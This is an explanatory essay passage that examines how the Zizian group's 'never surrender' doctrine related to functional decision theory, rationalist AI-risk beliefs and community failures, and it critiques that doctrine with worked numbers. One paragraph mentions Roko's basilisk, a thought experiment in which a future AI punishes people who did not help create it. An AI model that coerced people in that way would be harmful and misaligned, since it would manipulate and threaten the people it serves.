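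A blogger called Slimepriestess, who knew the group, argued that throwing Ziz out sooner would have made matters worse and led to a crisis sooner, because "you can't just inflict severe trauma on someone and wash your hands of them." A critic of this argument asked what the trauma was. If the workshops had caused it, the critic said, inviting Ziz to more of them would hardly have helped. The critic compared the argument to telling someone not to leave an abusive boyfriend because he might become violent, and suggested that perhaps CFAR could have offered to pay for therapy, if Ziz would have accepted it.

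Some evidence supports Slimepriestess's view. Danielson says that Ziz was much kinder before the reunion and hardened after the arrests, the threats and the hostility that followed. Someone familiar with her blog saw the posts grow steadily more hostile, as each angry response prompted a harsher one from Ziz. But a commenter challenged Danielson with a post in which Ziz describes threatening, apparently in earnest, to kill Danielson over an argument about money. The two were alone together on the water at the time, during the Rationalist Fleet project, which came before the protest. Rejection may have made Ziz angrier, but by her own account she had already made a death threat before it.

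### Who could exclude anyone

The user who defended the community's timing also asked who would have had the authority to keep Ziz out of public events or private group houses. In the CFAR thread of December 2019, Salamon had written that the Bay Area's factions did "not trust one another's judgment" enough to accept a common committee. She was answering a question about which independent organization would help CFAR most, and she wished that somebody would take care of the community's health. She thought Berkeley's REACH community center and its panel did part of the job, and that money for more was obtainable, since funding a position requires far less than a consensus. But she thought a person whom a committee ruled against might spread doubt about the committee.

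Each institution could exclude people only from its own events and platforms. CFAR could refund a ticket, and LessWrong could close an account. Organizers of meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex had a list of banned people, which by April 2020 included a "Z*" who was probably Ziz. According to a commenter under Danielson's post, most organizers did not know the list existed, and the organizers of one online meetup invited a person on it to be the main speaker. None of these bans could stop people from reading Sinceriously or moving to a lot in Vallejo. After Ophelia Bauckholt attended a CFAR event in 2019, Salamon asked colleagues not to invite her back, for reasons similar to those Salamon had given about Ziz. Bauckholt and Ziz were never at the same CFAR event, according to Bauman and Brown, but Bauckholt later became part of Ziz's circle.

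A body with wider powers might not have used them any better. The committee that chose the 2018 fellows had undisputed authority over who attended, and it admitted Ziz despite an objection from one of CFAR's founders.

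## Did Ziz's ideas come from rationalist decision theory and fear of AI?

Much of Ziz's thinking about conflict started from work by MIRI researchers on how a rational agent should act when others can predict its choices, although one of the people who wanted her at the 2018 fellowship valued her originality. Mojave calls the researchers' functional decision theory (FDT) the "theoretical basis for Zizian social conduct." Ziz had also moved to the Bay Area to work on AI risk. These links raise the question of how far the community produced the ideas it later warned people about.

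### Newcomb's problem and blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, explains the theory with Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued over since 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a predictor has already put either $1,000,000 or nothing in it. She put the million in only if she expected the agent to take box B alone. Her past predictions were right 99 percent of the time.

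Under causal decision theory, the standard rival, an agent considers what its physical act will cause. Nothing it does now can change what is in box B, so it takes both boxes. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning and usually leaves box B empty for such agents. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted, including in the predictor's model of it. It takes one box because the average payoff for that output is $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000), compared with $11,000 for taking both.

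This does not require the choice to affect the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but both display 7336 because they compute the same thing. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence," which requires more than correlation. In another of their examples, smokers tend to get cancer only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. An FDT agent in that imaginary world smokes, because the lesion does not model the agent or respond to its decisions.

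Accounts of Ziz's thinking often refer instead to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), which belongs to the same family and differs in ways that matter little here.

The theory's treatment of blackmail is closer to Ziz's concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares take their example from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. To avoid losing $1,000,000 herself, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal reasoner who receives the demand pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and this makes such people safe to blackmail. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who can predict the refusal never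 starts the program.

Strangely, an FDT agent refuses to pay even after the demand arrives, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost a million dollars. Suppose that 0.09 percent of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than paying $1,000 every time. Someone looking for a reason to stand firm despite terrible consequences could find one here without distorting the paper.

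But the agent's decision depends on the numbers. At an error rate above 0.1 percent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say it would pay at 0.011 percent, apparently a slip for 0.11.) FDT therefore has no general rule against giving in. It can also favor cooperation. In another of the paper's cases, a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue a dying hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. An FDT agent in the hitchhiker's place promises to pay and does, even though nobody can enforce the promise.

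All these examples state who is predicting whom. In real life a person has to work that out, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for doing so. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, though they think people manage fairly well with rough judgments. Anyone who uses FDT to settle a dispute with a landlord is relying on such a judgment.

### Never surrender

According to Mojave, Ziz and her associates thought it was never valid to surrender, because giving in is a strategy that invites coercion, while fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. Mojave lists "nosell" and "collapse the timeline" as phrases that went with this idea. Mojave grants that it "can often be a valid way to think about things," but objects to using it in every scenario without regard to which side is stronger. This criticism is fair. Mojave also suggests that the doctrine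 explains why the protesters screamed at police in 2019, but admits this is speculation.

A commenter on Danielson's post had taken notes on Ziz's blog and pointed to her remarks under two of its posts, *Net Negative* and *Punching Evil*. As the commenter understood her, refusing to back down from evil could "collapse" a possible timeline, so that the evil would never have challenged her. This resembles the blackmail case, except that Ziz seemed to give the same answer even when her opponent was nothing like an ideal predictor. The commenter could find no worked-out reasoning for this. Ziz had linked to an unpublished post called "the multiverse," where she may have meant to explain it.

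Some of her earlier writing points the same way. *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives*, by a writer who had discussed the subject with her, quotes an early post in which Ziz describes keeping a file of commitments. If she ever broke one, she would permanently lose the file's power. The post was about willpower, but she already thought a single exception was enough to destroy a policy. Later, in her account of the Rationalist Fleet years, she described a conflict with a roommate who, she said, had bruised her and damaged her door. She felt morally obliged not to let him gain by driving her out, and considered wrecking his car's engine.

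Slimepriestess, the blogger who opposed excluding Ziz, has denied that Ziz had a rule of always escalating, although a listener heard Slimepriestess add something about rebels not being supposed to surrender. Another LessWrong user doubts that Slimepriestess is a reliable guide to Ziz's philosophy, since she departs from it on important points.

In the form that critics attribute to Ziz, the argument goes roughly like this:

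1. People who use force or threats choose their targets by predicting who will give in.
2. Anyone who gives in when resistance is costly will therefore attract more threats.
3. Anyone who will always fight, and is known for it, will attract none.
4. The occasional fight costs less than a lifetime of giving in.
5. So one should fight in every confrontation, including those that have already begun.

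The first premise is true of many blackmailers and bullies, but not of everyone who makes a demand. Even when it is true, the third does not follow, because the other side may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may be strong enough not to care. The fourth depends entirely on the numbers.

Whether refusing is better than yielding depends on how bad a fight would be and how often a known policy of refusal prevents a confrontation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person loses 10 by yielding and 100 by fighting. People who yield are always confronted, while a known policy of refusal prevents the confrontation with probability *p*. The average loss from refusing is then 100(1 − *p*), so refusing is better only if *p* is greater than 0.9. At 0.95 the average loss is 5, half the loss from yielding, but at 0.5 it is 50. If the fight would be deadly and the loss were 10,000,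 the policy would have to work more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Police answering an emergency call do not fit those conditions. They come because somebody has reported a gun, and their arrival, like the lesion in the smoking example, does not depend on whether the people at the scene are willing to surrender. *p* is therefore close to zero, so refusing means a loss of about 100, compared with 10 for yielding. A reputation for resisting might even make things worse, since officers who expect a fight can bring more people and weapons. Mojave's point about power also applies here, because a police force can withstand a struggle that would ruin the person resisting.

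The policy also does badly when both sides follow it. Two drivers who never give way will crash if they meet on a one-lane bridge. An FDT agent that knew the other driver reasoned exactly as it did would have to count that crash against refusing to give way, much as it cooperates with its twin in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

The sensible part of the idea is older than the rationalist community. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages on LessWrong, includes the economist's observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. Threats also depend on position as well as resolve. Schelling noticed that a driver who has parked across a road leaves the decision to collide to the other driver, while a driver who threatens to ram a parked car has no such advantage.

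#### The argument over MIRI's payment

Ziz's side also judged MIRI by this standard. A commenter on Danielson's post argued that blackmail should predictably fail against an organization devoted to theories like TDT, but said MIRI had paid a man to end a campaign of harassment. The commenter considered this a minor failure to live by its beliefs. Someone replied that the man had lost more than he gained, so the payment would not tempt others. The commenter answered that people with little to lose are the most likely to try extortion, and that for them a payment in the tens of thousands of dollars might be worth months of effort.

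One participant assumed that MIRI must have promised never to pay, but nobody in the exchange produced such a statement. The respondent thought that some people had read Yudkowsky on TDT, drawn extremely confident conclusions about how everyone should behave, and started enforcing them. FDT allows a settlement if refusing would cost more on average, so the payment alone does not show hypocrisy. Judging whether MIRI calculated this correctly would require details of the settlement that are not public.

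### AI and enormous stakes

People can use decision theory to decide how to respond to a threat, but they need some other reason to think an ordinary dispute is worth dying for. Belief in an approaching AI catastrophe can be that reason. Someone who thinks an action has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people can value it at 8,000 lives, and almost any ordinary harm then looks small. The calculation is unreliable because nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion in a case like this. The action might also make the catastrophe more likely, for instance by discrediting everyone who warns about it. If that chance is equally large, the expected benefit is zero and the action still does the ordinary harm.

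In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan writes that many rationalists expect human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort, but few have the skills for AI research or policy. Some attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend hours trying to fix whatever in their own minds is holding them back. A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that this story gives every action great meaning, which is empowering but can also make people obsessed with whether they are bad. In this person's view, small things come to seem so important that big ones no longer stand out, and a gunfight with police could feel about as unusual as an argument over the dishes.

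In the December 2019 LessWrong thread, CFAR staff wrote about people becoming disoriented by AI scenarios. They recognized, independently of Ziz's case, that an idea could be worth taking seriously and still be hard on the people who did so.

Mojave quotes Ziz as having spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks," a reference to Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. The basilisk combines the community's fear of AI with its interest in blackmail. The threat only works if people respond to it, so someone frightened by it has an obvious reason to become a person who never gives in. Mojave's own, less charitable explanation is that Ziz dealt with her anxiety by trying to become a basilisk herself.

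Her complaint that MIRI ignored animals also had enormous stakes, because an AI loyal to meat-eating humans might make animal farming permanent. Mojave reports that Ziz's circle thought MIRI's attempts to "figure out human values" were a way of avoiding a simple truth that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already seen. A LessWrong user who had read the blog remembers Ziz denying that she was a Benthamite, so Mojave may have simplified her ethics.

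The objection about animals is serious, and a person can make it without wanting to hurt anybody. It becomes more dangerous when combined with Ziz's belief that people's basic moral natures hardly ever change. A vegan who thinks most meat-eaters are permanently evil has much less reason to argue with them than one who thinks they can change, and may conclude that only force will stop them.

### Where did the ideology come from?

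Many LessWrong users think Ziz misread a sound theory. *Functional Decision Theory* supports them, since the agents it describes check whether anyone is predicting them and give in when refusing would lose them too much. Some users add that ordinary people already refuse to reward bullies without any theory, and that decision theory should rarely make them act very differently. To explain the misreading, one user speculated that extreme stress can make people feel that everyone around them is modeling their decisions, even when there is hardly any such dependence, though another user doubted this. If private writing showed that Ziz or her associates tried to work out whether their opponents could predict them and got it wrong, that would suggest an honest mistake. If they never asked the question, they may have used the theory mainly to justify fights they already wanted.

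Brennan, a rationalist, gives the community more of the blame. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several troubled groups, some of them friends or former partners. Most stressed that beliefs were at the core of the trouble, and isolation made it worse. According to Brennan, the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, implicitly promised an art of thinking that would solve people's problems and place them among the few who would shape humanity's future. Newcomers who wanted that found ordinary people with modest advice. The community also admired "taking ideas seriously," which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency," which can mean breaking rules to reach a goal. Both habits helped some rationalists respond early to COVID-19, but they are much more dangerous in someone whose theory is wrong.

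Brennan says unequivocally that the violence of Ziz's circle came from a belief in always escalating when threatened, but also calls any account of the group's internal life speculative. The best evidence for Brennan's explanation is that members had argued for this belief for years before the deaths. Brennan also notes that Maximilian Snyder, who is charged with murdering Curtis Lind, seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If a jury convicts him and trial evidence connects the killing to what he read, that would strongly support Brennan's explanation. But prosecutors allege that the motive was to stop a witness from testifying, which requires no unusual decision theory.

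Brennan's comparison with other groups is less clear-cut. Brennan wrote that groups that built things or learned practical skills tended to stay healthy, while those that spent their days analyzing one another's minds did not. Rationalist Fleet was a very practical project, yet by Ziz's own account it was already full of bitter conflict. Brennan also wrote that the circle had no former members to ask, but Danielson has since published an account.

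Danielson blames a cynical view of people who are not vegan, made worse by the trauma that followed the 2019 protest and by an associate's belief that any moral flaw was a sign of eventual total corruption. Decision theory has no important part in this explanation. Danielson is still loyal to the memory of Ziz's better days, and the associate is dead and cannot answer. But Danielson held similar views and gave them up after moving to a small town where meat-eaters were repeatedly kind, which suggests that the cynicism was important.

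In *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion from 2025, one participant described the ideology as a mixture of rationalist and radical left-wing ideas, with some homemade additions such as hemisphere theory. The rationalist ideas were the importance of AI, a "warped" TDT and the hope of improving one's own mind. The belief that the state is an oppressor and that violence against it can be right came from anarchism, and veganism raised the moral stakes. This account explains more of the doctrine than decision theory does alone, and groups such as the Red Army Faction in West Germany show that political militants can kill without being influenced by decision theory. Its weakness is the choice of victims, who were a landlord, an associate's parents and a border agent, none of them an obvious target for militant vegans. Plans or messages that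 gave political reasons for choosing them would strengthen the account.

The doctrine may also have mattered less than the way the group lived. Brennan reports that many academics who study abusive groups see beliefs as rationalizations and attribute the real control to sleep loss, isolation and the leader's manipulation. A participant in the 2025 thread argued that under the theory of fixed good and evil cores, if Ziz was wholly good and a follower only half good, any disagreement could be blamed on the follower's evil half. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that people who joined the circle tended to vanish from the internet for months. Danielson, however, denies that there was a cult before March 2022 and thinks that Ziz was a moderating influence. Testimony from people who lived with her later, or messages in which she gave orders, could help settle this. If people who barely knew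 her committed the violence on their own, her dominance would explain much less.

In *Viliam's Shortform*, the rationalist Viliam admits that the community makes many mistakes but cannot find a specific lesson in this one. He worries that blaming journalists would be too convenient. A common defense is that many people have read about FDT, fear AI or refuse to eat meat, and almost none of them are violent. This shows that none of those beliefs is enough on its own to cause violence, but a belief could still raise the risk, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. Testing this would require comparing rates of violence among rationalists and similar communities, and a single small circle is a poor basis for a rate. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their philosophical justifications make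 better stories.
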